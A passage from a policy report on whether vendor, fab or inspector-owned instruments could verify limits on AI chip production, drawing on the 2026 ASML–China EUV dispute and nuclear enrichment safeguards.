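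A machine in storage produces no data. Benchmark.pl's *Chiny wykupiły maszyny na zapas. Mogą mieć ich setki* (2026) reports claims that China has been buying ASML machines in bulk, perhaps 90 a year, and keeping them in warehouses. The manufacturer might not be able to tell a machine still in its crate from one that a fab had installed without connecting it, so someone would have to check in person.

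Manufacturers can also lose track of old machines when they change hands. ASML offers to move machines for customers, but an owner can use another company for the move and for later repairs. HGP Auction's *ASML 1250B Lens Data Performance Summary*, which covers an older scanner offered for sale, contains test results from between 2005 and 2012. It has no recent data on throughput, and one suspiciously perfect reading carries the note "not sure if accurate". A firm that repairs such machines might keep good records, but an inspectorate would have to find the firm and persuade it to share them.

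ASML also has competitors in DUV. Fedasiuk and Torres put its share of immersion DUV shipments at 90 per cent, and Nikon of Japan makes most of the rest. Nikon Precision's *Options and Upgrades* lists functions that correct dose and focus within each field, so its scanners must handle much of the same information as ASML's. An inspectorate would need a separate agreement with Nikon and would have to check that the two companies counted passes in the same way. Canon sells older types of DUV scanner, which can print the coarser layers of an advanced chip. It also sells a machine that presses patterns into the film instead of projecting them, and a count of optical exposures would miss the layers made that way.

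These companies' records would not cover machines built in China. Liu (2026), in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, reports that analysts did not expect Chinese DUV machines to threaten ASML's dominance unless the United States intervened. If Chinese fabs switched to Chinese machines, the manufacturer would answer to the same government as the fab, and the manufacturer's data would lose much of the independence that makes vendor data attractive.

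Export policy could speed up that change. Fedasiuk and Torres want the United States and its allies to stop ASML from servicing capable DUV machines in China, and the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would restrict both sales and servicing. Fouquet has warned that a complete ban on DUV sales would push Chinese companies to develop their own machines faster, though ASML has a commercial interest in saying so. A service ban would also end the visits during which ASML's engineers can see how the machines have been used, so it might slow China's chip production but make it harder to measure.

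## Could vendor or fab data serve as evidence of compliance?

In June 2026, US officials told ASML they feared that one of its EUV machines had reached China, and ASML responded partly with its own records. The dispute was about export controls, not production limits, but it is the closest case so far to a public test of vendor data.

### The dispute over a machine in China

ASML has never been allowed to sell EUV machines to China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) dates the block on sales to 2019. On 19 June 2026, Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told senior ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. Unnamed officials also said that ASML had exported EUV-related equipment to China, including special transport systems for the machines.

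The officials refused to show Bloomberg their evidence, saying it was too sensitive. Loizos (2026) writes in *The US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China* that they apparently did not show it to ASML either. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof that a complete machine was in China.

ASML told Reuters that it "has never shipped an EUV machine to China", nor any component, module or equipment specially designed for one, as Shah, Dey and Peverieri report in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*. The company also circulated a presentation titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China", which Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* describes, citing Bloomberg. In the presentation, ASML counted 314 EUV systems in operation worldwide and 26 retired, none of them in China. It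 also said that the scanners communicate with ASML continuously, which lets the company detect interruptions and abnormal activity, and that customers cannot dismantle, move and reinstall a machine without its help.

ASML also kept its best evidence private. The press accounts give totals from the presentation, but no connection records or list of machines by serial number and location. ASML had an obvious reason to withhold such a list, which would expose its customers' capacity. Outsiders therefore had to judge the dispute without evidence for the accusation or the records behind ASML's total.

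The Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports, did not publicly take a side. The foreign ministry's internal note of 3 July, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), described Bloomberg's article as sharing rumours. A week later, in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, trade minister Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament that the authorities act when they have cause to, and that they had none at that time. Sjoerdsma would not say whether the United States had shared any evidence. The Dutch response counts slightly in ASML's favour, since Dutch officials can see export records that journalists cannot, but the Netherlands also has a strong interest in protecting its most valuable company.

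By 29 July nobody had published evidence for the accusation, according to Gilli, Gilli and colleagues' *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (2026). The public argument then moved to the MATCH Act, a US bill that would restrict DUV machines. It would give allies 150 days to align their export controls with US ones, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Dutch government opposed the bill's reach beyond US borders and was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop it. If it passed, the government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures. This account comes from Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper's summary of Bloomberg and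 Reuters reports. By early December the EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, had also raised concerns about the bill, according to The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026).

### What ASML's records could settle

If the machines do report continuously, ASML's records are good evidence of the status of the connected machines it knows about. An EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes. A thief would have to switch it off, take it apart, fly it out on several aircraft and rebuild it. The machine would stop reporting for at least several weeks, and ASML's engineers, who work inside customers' fabs, would see that it was missing.

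If each of the 314 machines lost its connection once a month because of maintenance or a network fault, ASML would see about ten interruptions a day, nearly all of them innocent, and would have little reason to investigate one that lasted an hour. An hour is far too short to move a scanner but long enough to print a couple of hundred wafers. The connection records are therefore much better at showing where a machine is than at showing everything it has done.

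Even the inventory has gaps, because some machines are neither operating nor retired. ASML shipped 48 EUV systems in 2025, or nearly one a week, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, and each takes time to install. One machine, which the Chinese chipmaker SMIC bought, has been in that position for years because it never left the Netherlands. An auditor would want to count every EUV machine ASML has shipped and account for each as operating, retired, in transit or in storage. Inspectors draw up a similar balance at an enrichment plant, but here nearly all the figures would come from ASML.

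Inspectors would have to travel a lot to check the total in person. If one of the 314 machines were missing and they visited 31 at random, they would have about a 10 per cent chance of choosing the missing one. Random sampling works better when an operator steals a little uranium from each of sixty cylinders, because checking any of the sixty could reveal the theft. The connection records would help inspectors find a missing scanner, because they could start with the machines that had gone longest without connecting.

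Machine records would not reveal diverted parts, because a spare mirror in a warehouse transmits no data. Gilli and colleagues count over 100,000 components in an EUV system, or roughly 700,000 including the parts inside its subsystems, from about 5,000 suppliers. Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told Loizos that machines no longer in use had been dismantled and returned to the company. If so, ASML should have records of the 26 retired systems, but an inspector would also want to know what happened to their parts.

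ASML's denial also covers only what ASML itself shipped, and only parts "specially designed" for EUV. A supplier, customer or dealer could have sent parts to China. A US official might classify a part that fits both EUV and DUV machines as EUV-related, while ASML might classify it as ordinary DUV equipment, so they could disagree about components without either lying. Dutch controls allow some trade of this kind. According to Techzine, when an investigation found that ASML had supplied a component to a Chinese institute with military links, the Dutch foreign ministry said that not every component plays a strategic role and that products that need no licence are not subject to control.

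Parts can be useful even to someone who has no complete machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in China. Gilli and colleagues write that the engineers reportedly did this by reverse-engineering older machines and studying their components. They doubt that this will lead to a competitive scanner soon, because most of the difficulty is in making the parts work together. Even so, the prototype means that signs of EUV work at a Chinese site would no longer prove that an ASML machine was there.

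ASML's records would also omit that prototype and any scanners from Nikon, Canon or Chinese manufacturers. ASML makes about 83 per cent of all lithography equipment.

The presentation's claim about continuous communication was also about EUV machines, and ASML says none of those are in China. Chinese fabs make their advanced chips with DUV machines. ASML shipped 131 immersion DUV systems worldwide in 2025, and it made no similar public claim about them during the dispute. The vendor's coverage would therefore be least certain in China, which other governments would most want to check if an agreement limited chip production there.

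### Four sources compared

Enrichment plants provide two useful comparisons: OLEM, which the IAEA owns, and the system at Georges Besse II, which relies on the operator's sensors.

| | OLEM | Georges Besse II | Vendor data | Fab data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the sensor | IAEA, except for a shared pressure gauge | Orano | The fab owns the scanner; ASML designs it and writes its software | The fab |
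| First point at which data are protected | Inside the sealed instrument, which signs each record | On Euratom's servers, beyond the data diode | When a copy reaches ASML, which could still alter it | None that an outsider can rely on |
| Completeness | Enrichment in each monitored pipe, but no flow | Weights every ten minutes at all feed and withdrawal stations, plus enrichment | Connected ASML machines; the contents and gaps are not public | Potentially every machine and wafer, but only what the fab discloses |
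| Independent cross-checks | Gas samples and cylinder weights | Uranium balance, samples and unannounced visits | Service visits, spare parts, other vendors' machines | Vendor's copy, suppliers' sales, customers' orders |
| Incentives | The IAEA wants a true reading; a cheating operator wants a low one | Orano needs accurate weights and gains from fewer inspections | ASML needs export licences, but also its customers' goodwill | The fab needs accurate data for itself, but could gain by showing inspectors less |
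| Confidentiality | Encryption hides readings from the operator | The ten-minute interval hides rapid changes in flow | Private contracts protect customers' secrets | Includes recipes, yields and customers' orders |
| Effect of disconnection | Signed records accumulate until storage or power runs out | Readings stop arriving, but inspectors can still weigh and sample cylinders | ASML may notice the silence but not what the machine printed | The fab keeps producing, and an inspector may not notice |

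Sensor ownership matters less than one might expect. Orano owns every load cell at Georges Besse II, yet the IAEA relies on them enough to have suspended its monthly inspections. The IAEA can do this because Orano cannot withdraw a reading after sending it, inspectors arrive unannounced, and the plant's uranium accounts have to balance. Fab data currently have none of these safeguards. Vendor data have a weak form of custody, since the fab cannot change ASML's copy, but ASML has its own interests in the outcome and no inspectorate has a right to the data.

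The last row may be the most important. If Orano's data stop for a day, inspectors can still weigh the cylinders that hold that day's uranium. But wafers that a scanner prints while disconnected can leave the fab as ordinary-looking chips, and no inventory at the fab has to balance afterwards.

### An illustration of missing exposures

The numbers here are illustrative and do not describe a particular fab. Suppose a scanner can expose 230 wafers an hour and works for 80 per cent of the time:

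230 × 24 × 0.80 = 4,416 exposures a day

If each finished wafer needs 20 exposures, this is enough for about 221 finished wafers a day. In practice a fab would spread each wafer's exposures over several scanners, so 221 is this machine's share of the fab's output.

Suppose 10 per cent of the exposures never appear in the records. Inspectors would see 3,974 exposures and conclude that the scanner's share was 199 wafers. They would miss about 22 wafers a day, or about 8,000 a year. At 60 large AI processors per wafer, the missed wafers could hold more than 480,000 processors a year, including defective ones.

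The number of wafers a gap would hide depends on how many passes the scanner makes a day and how many each wafer needs. ASML's published totals imply that the average EUV machine made about 925 passes a day in 2022, and at that rate a 10 per cent gap would hide about 1,700 wafers a year. The same gap on a DUV scanner running at the full 4,416 passes a day would hide about 1,600 wafers a year if each wafer needed a hundred passes.

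A fab could easily explain this gap. At 80 per cent use, the scanner runs 19.2 hours a day, so 10 per cent of its output takes less than two hours. If the fab disconnected the scanner for that time each day and described it as maintenance, recorded use would fall to 72 per cent, and the scanner would seem slightly unreliable. ASML's datasets already have gaps, so a few missing hours would not stand out.

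If the records identified each wafer, deleting exposures at random would be easy to notice. With 10 per cent of passes missing, only about 12 per cent of wafers (0.9²⁰) would still have all 20 passes recorded, and the rest would appear to have missing layers. To avoid this, a fab would have to remove whole wafers from the records of every scanner that printed them. Inspectors who received only a daily total could not distinguish between the two methods.

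### Which other counts would expose the gap?

ASML's copy of the scanner log would not help if the fab had disconnected the machine first or altered the log inside it. A running counter would be harder to falsify than a list of events. If the counter rose by 442 between the last message before a disconnection and the first message after it, the scanner had been working during its supposed maintenance. To hide that work, the fab would have to reset or alter the counter as well.

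The best independent count of wafers might come from the machine next to the scanner that coats them with light-sensitive film (photoresist) before each EUV exposure. Tokyo Electron makes essentially all of these machines, according to Gilli and colleagues. In the example, the coating machine would have coated about 4,416 wafers on a day when the scanner's records showed 3,974. Ordinary rework would not explain the difference, because a stripped and reprinted wafer passes through both machines again.

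This comparison is vulnerable because the fab hosts both machines and could disconnect them together or delete the same wafers from both logs. However, it would need to deceive two manufacturers from different countries, whose machines record different things.

An inspectorate could also make a cruder check from outside the fab by tracking its supplies. A fab that secretly finished 22 wafers a day would need 22 more blank wafers a day and about 11 per cent more photoresist than its declared output required. A small group of mostly Japanese companies supplies the EUV photoresist used in volume production, so the inspectorate would have few sellers to ask. But fabs also use blank wafers for testing, and the amount of photoresist per wafer varies with the process. A fab might be able to pass off an 11 per cent difference as waste, at least for a few months. It could also have stockpiled supplies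 before the agreement began.

Masks would not reveal hidden wafers, because a fab can print them with the same masks as the declared ones. The total light used would help only if inspectors also knew the dose. The laser's own count would not be independent of ASML if the laser was built by Cymer, an ASML subsidiary.

Later steps in chip production could provide better evidence than another reading from the scanner. Someone has to cut the extra wafers into chips, test them, package them and install them in computers. Half a million AI processors would be hard to use in secret, although a State that also controlled the packaging plants and data centres could hide them more easily. This evidence would come months after the exposures, but the delay may be acceptable because a hidden stock of processors is less urgent than a few days' production of weapons-grade uranium.

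### The case for vendor data

ASML already has people and communication links inside its customers' fabs, where an inspectorate has neither. Its support engineers work there in twelve-hour shifts, day and night, and a fab that excluded them would soon have trouble keeping its EUV machines running. An inspectorate starting today would have to negotiate access to every site and recruit people who understood the equipment.

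Experienced scanner engineers are hard to find. ASML trains support engineers for close to a year before letting them work on a machine unsupervised. Gilli and colleagues describe an engineer who detected a coming failure by feeling a slight distortion in a cooling hose. Someone with that much experience could probably judge whether a fab's explanation for two hours of daily maintenance was plausible, but an inspector with only a spreadsheet could not.

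Using existing data would also be cheap. Developers spent years designing, testing and certifying OLEM, whereas ASML already collects some record of the wafers exposed. The main extra costs would be extracting the relevant figures, protecting them and paying for audits.

The manufacturer, ASML, is also a separate company from the fab, so it would not gain directly from a customer's hidden wafers if an agreement limited production. It also has its own reasons to keep track of its machines. A US court found in 2018 that a competitor founded by former ASML staff had stolen ASML's secrets. ASML could also lose its export licences if it concealed a violation. Loizos similarly argues, about the 2026 accusation, that ASML would be risking a great deal for one illegal sale.

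American legislators already treat ASML's records as evidence. In late 2024 the House of Representatives' China committee asked the company for a list of its 30 main Chinese customers and details of all the equipment it had delivered to them, according to IO+. The Dutch government said that ASML would decide how to answer. The committee could use such a list to decide where to look, but not to determine what any machine had printed.

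### The case against vendor data

ASML has commercial reasons to avoid unwelcome findings. It expected China to account for about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). If ASML reported that a Chinese fab was breaking a limit, it could lose that customer and strengthen the case for restricting the rest of its Chinese business. Its other customers might also wonder what it was reporting about them.

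ASML's past sales illustrate this pressure, though they are not evidence that it would falsify a record. In 2023 the United States and the Netherlands secretly agreed to limit deliveries of immersion DUV machines to China. According to The Japan Times (2024), sales surged anyway, as ASML turned to Chinese customers to make up for weak demand elsewhere and the Dutch government permitted more shipments. ASML has denied knowingly breaking any agreement with a government.

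ASML depends on Dutch export licences and faces a US bill that could stop it from servicing machines. A government that controls ASML's access to markets might demand more data than an agreement allows, or press the company to interpret ambiguous data as a violation. The accuser may also have commercial interests. Loizos notes that Lutnick's department had agreed to put up to $150 million into xLight, an American company that develops light sources for chipmaking.

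ASML has already faced public suspicion that it might serve one government. A Dutch book published in November 2025 claimed that the company had offered to inform Washington about Chinese fabs. In its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), ASML called any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf "not only factually incorrect but significantly misleading". It said it had warned the authors in writing before publication that the book contained highly inaccurate statements. A column in the trade magazine Bits&Chips the following month also criticized the accusations as unsupported and argued that governments, not companies, are responsible for export policy.

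The public record does not show who is right about the offer. But even if the claim is false, it could make vendor data less useful as evidence. A Chinese fab that believed it might limit what its scanners sent to ASML, and Beijing could reject an incriminating count as American intelligence. If ASML reported that a Chinese fab was complying, a suspicious US government could say the company was protecting its sales. Much the same happened in the 2026 dispute, when ASML produced its totals but the officials who doubted its good faith could not check them and did not have to accept them.

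ASML may also be unwilling or unable to judge compliance. In a written reply to Dutch television, ASML (2025) said that suppliers cannot determine for themselves whether a Chinese chipmaker falls under export controls. It is reasonable for suppliers to leave that judgment to others, especially under a production limit, because ASML's engineers could say how many wafers a machine had exposed but might be unable to tell whether a reticle with an innocuous name carried an AI processor.

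A further problem is that the ASML staff who visit Chinese fabs most often would be the least prepared to recognise a stray EUV part. ASML separates staff who may work with EUV technology from those who may not, and its employees in China have no access. This protects the technology but leaves them less able to identify it.

Finally, the data travel over the fab's network, so the fab can cut them off at any time. ASML could respond by withholding parts, but by then the fab might already have made undeclared wafers. If the fab had a good reason for isolating the machine, such as a cyber-attack, ASML would be punishing an honest customer.

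### What fab data could add

The fab's own records cover more of what inspectors need. A fab has to track every wafer through hundreds of steps on machines from many manufacturers and know which product it will become. Its records could therefore show whether it had 5,000 finished wafers or 10,000 half-finished ones, and they would include Nikon's and Canon's scanners as well as ASML's. The production line depends on these records, so a fab could not simply corrupt them. To cheat, it would have to maintain an accurate set for its engineers and a false set for inspectors, and keep the two consistent for years.

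Producing a false set of data takes effort, but software could do much of the work by filtering out certain lots before an outsider received anything. The false set could be perfectly consistent because it would be real production data with some wafers removed. The State-backed adversary that Tolk and Zendel describe would have little difficulty doing this.

Confidentiality is also a bigger problem with fab data than with vendor data. Records detailed enough to follow every wafer would reveal yields, customers' orders and the sequence of steps that a fab has spent years refining. A fab could limit what it shares to daily totals, much as Orano supplies weights only every ten minutes, but inspectors could then no longer notice wafers with missing layers.

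On present evidence, inspectors would do best to treat a fab's records as a declaration, like an enrichment operator's accounts, and test them against the manufacturer's records. A match would be the strongest evidence of compliance for an EUV machine that is continuously connected to ASML and regularly visited by its engineers, in a country with little reason to cheat. It would be much weaker evidence for an older DUV machine that ASML's staff see twice a year. If the records disagreed, inspectors would have a good reason to ask for access to the fab, but no existing agreement would oblige the fab to let them in.

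## Which enrichment-plant practices could be applied to scanners?

Researchers have proposed several schemes for letting inspectors into fabs. These schemes cover who should inspect and what to look for, but none includes a working design for an instrument on a scanner. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with some of the problems such an instrument would raise, and a few of their solutions might work better in a fab than at an enrichment plant.

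### Existing proposals for fabs

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) comes closest to describing an instrument. In its hypothetical scheme, States declare their chip-making machines, and inspectors look for under-reported production with "in-line instrumentation" on the machines or their power systems. Inspectors also check what materials the fab buys and monitor what leaves the building. Baker thinks in-line instruments and inspections together could have at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting each attempt to send large numbers of chips to undeclared locations. But the scheme does not specify what the instruments would measure, where they would attach or how inspectors would authenticate the data, so this estimate is a judgement about equipment that nobody has designed.

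Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could count a fab's lithography machines or measure its floor area to estimate its maximum output. This would expose a wildly false declaration but probably not a moderately false one. In 2022 ASML's busiest EUV machines made more than three times as many passes a day as the average machine, so a maximum based on the busiest machines would leave room to hide many wafers. Wasil and colleagues also suggest stationing inspectors at fabs permanently and examining chips partway through production.

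The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has published two of the fuller schemes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits at the fewer than 20 facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which processors and memory would be monitored from fabrication until the finished chips were in declared data centres. The treaty leaves the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex.

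Their draft does put useful pressure on fabs, because any fab that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Iran kept enriching uranium after it made the IAEA remove OLEM, but a fab that disconnected an instrument would lose the right to produce. The draft also suggests how inspectors might get into Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA safeguards through an agreement with the agency and the United States, and Scher and colleagues propose something similar for chips.

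They cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent for monitoring factories. It let inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving a missile plant. Chips are much harder to detect at a gate, because a carrier of 25 wafers can hold 1,500 large AI processors and a person can lift it. In the earlier example of missing exposures, the scanner's hidden output was about 22 wafers a day, which would not fill one carrier.

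*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists fab inspections, and suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to verify that a fab has shut down. Electricity use is good evidence of a shutdown because a working fab needs a great deal of power, but it is much less useful for counting the wafers in a fab that is allowed to operate.

The most serious objection to applying these practices to scanners is that inspectors might learn trade secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect chipmakers and their governments to resist strongly if inspectors want to verify how advanced chips are designed and made. But counting wafers requires far less information, so fabs might accept it more readily.

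A wafer count does not show what the fab printed, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it. Inspectors may not need to image them, because AI chips are recognisable by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory, as Scher and colleagues point out. Manufacturers add this memory when they package the chips, so it may be better to count wafers at the scanner and identify the product at the packaging plant.

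These gaps remained in 2026. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including those of Wasil, Harack, Scher and their colleagues. Three include fab inspections and six include tracking chip production, but the comparison has no category for instruments on a fab's machines. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the proposals pay more attention to chips already under monitoring than to controlling new production. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect production monitoring to be feasible, because few companies make advanced chips.

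### Three possible designs

These designs are inferences from how scanners and nuclear instruments work, and no source describes testing any of them as a way to verify a production limit.

| | Counter outside the scanner | Sealed signal module | Logs in inspectors' custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data path | Light beams at the wafer opening, or current sensors on power cables, to a sealed recorder | A copy of the scanner's firing signal to a sealed module that counts and signs | The fab's or ASML's computers, through a data diode, to inspectors' servers |
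| What it proves | How many wafers went in and out, or roughly when the machine was working | How many fields and wafers the signal accounts for | What the company recorded at the time |
| What inspectors must trust | That wafers have no other way in | That the cable carries the signal that really fires the laser | The scanner's software and every computer before the diode |
| What it reveals | Productivity and downtime | Productivity, plus dose and field layout if the module releases details | Possibly customers' orders and the fab's process |
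| How it could fail | A second opening, a blocked beam or a disguised power pattern | A bypass cable or a false signal | Records that were false from the start |

### Counting wafers from outside

Wafers normally enter a production scanner through an opening from the machine that coats them. An inspectorate could mount two infrared beams across that opening. The order in which a wafer broke the beams would show whether it was going in or out, and infrared light would not expose the light-sensitive film. A sealed recorder would add each wafer to a running total and sign the total with its own key. The fab normally has to develop and etch each layer before printing the next, so it would gain little by exposing a wafer twice in one visit. The number of wafers entering should therefore be close to the number of passes.

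The inspectorate would own all the equipment that measures and signs the data, with no equivalent of OLEM's shared pressure gauge. But a fab could load wafers through another port, just as an enrichment operator could build a pipe around OLEM. Inspectors would have to seal the other ports or put cameras on them, and check after each repair that nobody had added a port.

The counter would also have to be very accurate. If it missed 1 per cent of wafers and the fab knew this, the fab could hide about 44 of a scanner's 4,416 daily passes. At 20 passes and 60 processors per wafer, that is enough to make about 48,000 processors a year, including defective ones. Across a thousand scanners in several countries, the hidden total could be very large even though each discrepancy would look trivial.

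Contamination is the main practical objection to this version. A single particle can ruin a chip, and the sensors would be close to the path of every wafer. The fab would reasonably want to approve the materials, clean the device and control who installed it. It might refuse the sensors until someone had shown that they did not increase defects.

Current sensors avoid this problem because inspectors could clamp them around power cables on the floor below the cleanroom. The sensors would not touch the scanner's electronics, so they would add little cyber risk, and inspectors might be able to fit them without stopping the machine. OLEM has a similar advantage because it sits outside the cascade halls, in areas where operators worry less about visitors.

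A scanner that exposes 230 wafers an hour accelerates its stages and runs its light source in a cycle that repeats about every 16 seconds. If a fab said a scanner was down for maintenance but used it to print the 442 missing wafers from the earlier example, inspectors might see 442 regular cycles in the scanner's electrical current over nearly two hours, and would want an explanation.

However, engineers also move the stages and fire the laser during maintenance, so the cycles might not come from production. A fab could also use batteries or other equipment to disguise the pattern. Scher and Thiergart similarly think a State could easily defeat attempts to classify the work of a data-centre chip from its power use. Power readings would therefore be better for deciding when to investigate than for counting wafers.

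### Signing a copy of the scanner's signals

Gigaphoton's monitoring system already counts fields and wafers from the signals that trigger a DUV laser. An inspectorate would need to move the counting into its own sealed module.

The module would receive a copy of the firing signal through an electrical barrier, as Sandia's EDAS box received the weight data at Springfields. The module would count each burst as a field and use the longer pauses to separate wafers. At 4,416 wafers a day and 96 fields per wafer, it would count about 424,000 fields a day. It could then delete the details and sign only the daily totals.

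Deleting the details would protect most of the fab's secrets. The number of bursts per wafer indicates how the fab has divided the wafer into fields, and the number of pulses in a burst helps indicate the dose. Inspectors do not need either figure for a basic count. But the fab would have to trust that the module deleted the details, and inspectors would have to trust that the fab had not altered the module.

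Both sides could examine the design, choose units at random from the same batch, then dismantle some and install others. Harack and colleagues explain that this is difficult with advanced chips because taking some apart cannot prove that the others are identical. They add that specialists can reliably image simpler, single-layer chips with much larger features. A module that only counts pulses and signs totals needs little computing power, so its designers could use old, simple chips that are easier to check.

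A fab could still defeat an authentic module by firing the laser through a second cable. Inspectors could make the module less vulnerable by sealing the connection close to the laser and comparing the module's total with the wafer counter's. The laser also fires during calibration, when there is no wafer on the stage, so the module might overcount unless the scanner supplied a second signal to show when a wafer was present. The inspectorate would then have to authenticate that signal too.

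Connecting the module to an EUV scanner would be harder because ASML supplies the light source as well as the scanner, so the useful signals are inside a system whose details ASML keeps private. An inspectorate would need ASML's help to find the right connection and make sure the module did not disturb the dose.

The fab would also insist on a way to bypass the module if it failed. If downtime cost 2,000 euros a minute, an eight-hour installation would cost almost a million euros, so inspectors would have to fit the modules during planned maintenance. Fedasiuk and Torres count several hundred immersion DUV machines in China. If there are 400, teams would have to fit modules to about 15 machines a week to finish in one six-month maintenance cycle. Stopping ASML from servicing these machines, as Fedasiuk and Torres recommend, would remove the best opportunity to install the modules.

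### Taking custody of the logs

The third design would be the quickest to start, because scanners already produce the logs. The fab or ASML would send each record, preferably within minutes, to servers that only the inspectorate could alter. Orano does something similar with its cylinder weights at Georges Besse II, where inspectors also arrive unannounced. Sending ASML's copy as well as the fab's would help, but it would not protect against changes made inside the scanner.

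A fab would not want to hand over a complete history of every wafer. It could use cryptographic commitments, which Harack and colleagues recommend for several kinds of AI verification. The fab would calculate a short code from each record combined with a long random number, then give inspectors the code immediately but keep the record. If inspectors later asked for the record, they could recalculate the code to confirm that the fab had not changed anything. The random number stops inspectors from discovering a record's contents by trying likely values.

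This would let inspectors check a small sample without seeing everything, but it would not reveal wafers that the fab had left out of the log. To find those, inspectors would have to start with the wafers. They could arrive unannounced, choose carriers at random, read the wafers' identity marks and ask for the matching records. If 10 per cent of the lots were missing from the log, a random sample of 20 carriers would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one missing lot (1 − 0.9²⁰).

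Fabs are well suited to this kind of check because an advanced chip typically spends around three months in production. A fab that secretly finished 22 wafers a day would have about 2,000 hidden wafers in progress, enough to fill 80 carriers. It would have to keep them out of the log each time they returned to a scanner and out of sight each time inspectors visited. An enrichment plant can hide a diversion much more quickly because gas passes through it in far less time.

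The odds depend on inspectors choosing at random. To prevent a random choice, the fab could use its automated transport to move carriers to a storage area while inspectors waited at the entrance, or its staff could describe the hidden lots as test wafers. Inspectors would need the right to enter storage areas and would have to record test wafers the same way as production wafers.

Inspectors would also need permission to visit before the evidence disappeared. AMC Insights (2026), published by Uppsala University, points out that States tend not to demand challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. It proposes that anomalies in computing data trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. At a fab, the same rule could trigger an inspection if, for example, the number of coated wafers exceeded the number of logged exposures for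 a week.

### Which practices would transfer?

Protection at the source would transfer well to an external wafer counter, because the sensor, recorder and keys could share one sealed enclosure or sit close together. It would transfer only partly to the signal module, which cannot protect the signal before it reaches the cable. Logs have the least protection. ASML could improve this by making new scanners sign each event internally, but inspectors would then have to trust ASML's software and its protection of the keys. Signing a log on the fab's host computer would be much less useful, because the fab could change the log before it was signed.

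A data diode would work in a fab as it does at an enrichment plant, and fabs may have more reason to want one. If operators worry that ASML could disable a scanner remotely, they are unlikely to accept another outside device that can receive commands. With a diode, however, the receiving computer cannot send a request for a missing record, so the instrument would have to number its records and send each one several times. If 1 per cent of transmissions failed independently, sending each record three times would reduce the chance of losing it to one in a million.

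Coarse sampling is easier with scanners than at enrichment plants. If weight readings are too far apart, inspectors can miss a cylinder's full or empty weight, but a scanner's running counter includes every wafer whether they read it hourly or weekly. Inspectors could therefore receive one total a day and learn little about brief slowdowns or individual orders.

The fab would gain some room to cheat, because it could claim that a discrepancy arose at a convenient time during the day. The instrument could store encrypted hourly totals in case inspectors needed to resolve a dispute. The agreement would have to specify who could decrypt them and when, or the fab might not trust that they would stay encrypted.

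Inspectors would probably still want the fab to declare its wafer count before they disclosed their own. A fab that knew the counter had missed 44 wafers could leave those 44 out of its declaration. Keeping the reading secret would be less effective than at an enrichment plant, because a fab could install its own counter beside the inspectors' counter and learn how often the inspectors' counter failed. It would be better to make the instrument accurate enough that its errors were not worth exploiting.

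The IAEA also uses "mailbox" declarations, in which an operator commits to figures and keeps the material available for a time so that inspectors can check the figures. Baker suggests a similar holding period for AI chips at data centres and storage sites. A fab could hold finished wafers for a day before sending them on, which would add about 1 per cent to a three-month production time. Customers might accept that, although a longer delay would be expensive.

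Inspector approval of software updates would be the hardest practice to transfer. The inspectorate could control the software in its own counter or module, but ASML and the fab need to update scanners for many reasons unrelated to verification. They would not want to delay a security patch while inspectors reviewed it, and ASML would not want to share the code.

A more realistic rule would require repeating a test after each update. The fab could run 25 wafers with 96 fields each, and the module should count exactly 2,400 fields. This would detect accidental changes to the signal, but not malicious software that behaved normally during the test and hid fields later. An external wafer counter would not depend on the scanner's software, which is a strong argument for using one even if it reveals less.

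Involving inspectors early in design would make all of this easier, as it does at enrichment plants. For scanners, an inspectorate would need to work with ASML and Nikon as well as the fabs. The manufacturers could build a mounting point for a sensor and a documented connection for a module into each new machine.

Most of the scanners that matter over the next few years are already in use and would need retrofitting. Cooperation on future models would not help with these. Designers should also start well before a treaty is ready. Harack and colleagues note that work on verification equipment for the 1987 missile treaty began years before the signing, and they think both sides will need to design and build some AI verification hardware together.

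### The Capenhurst centre and a possible test fab

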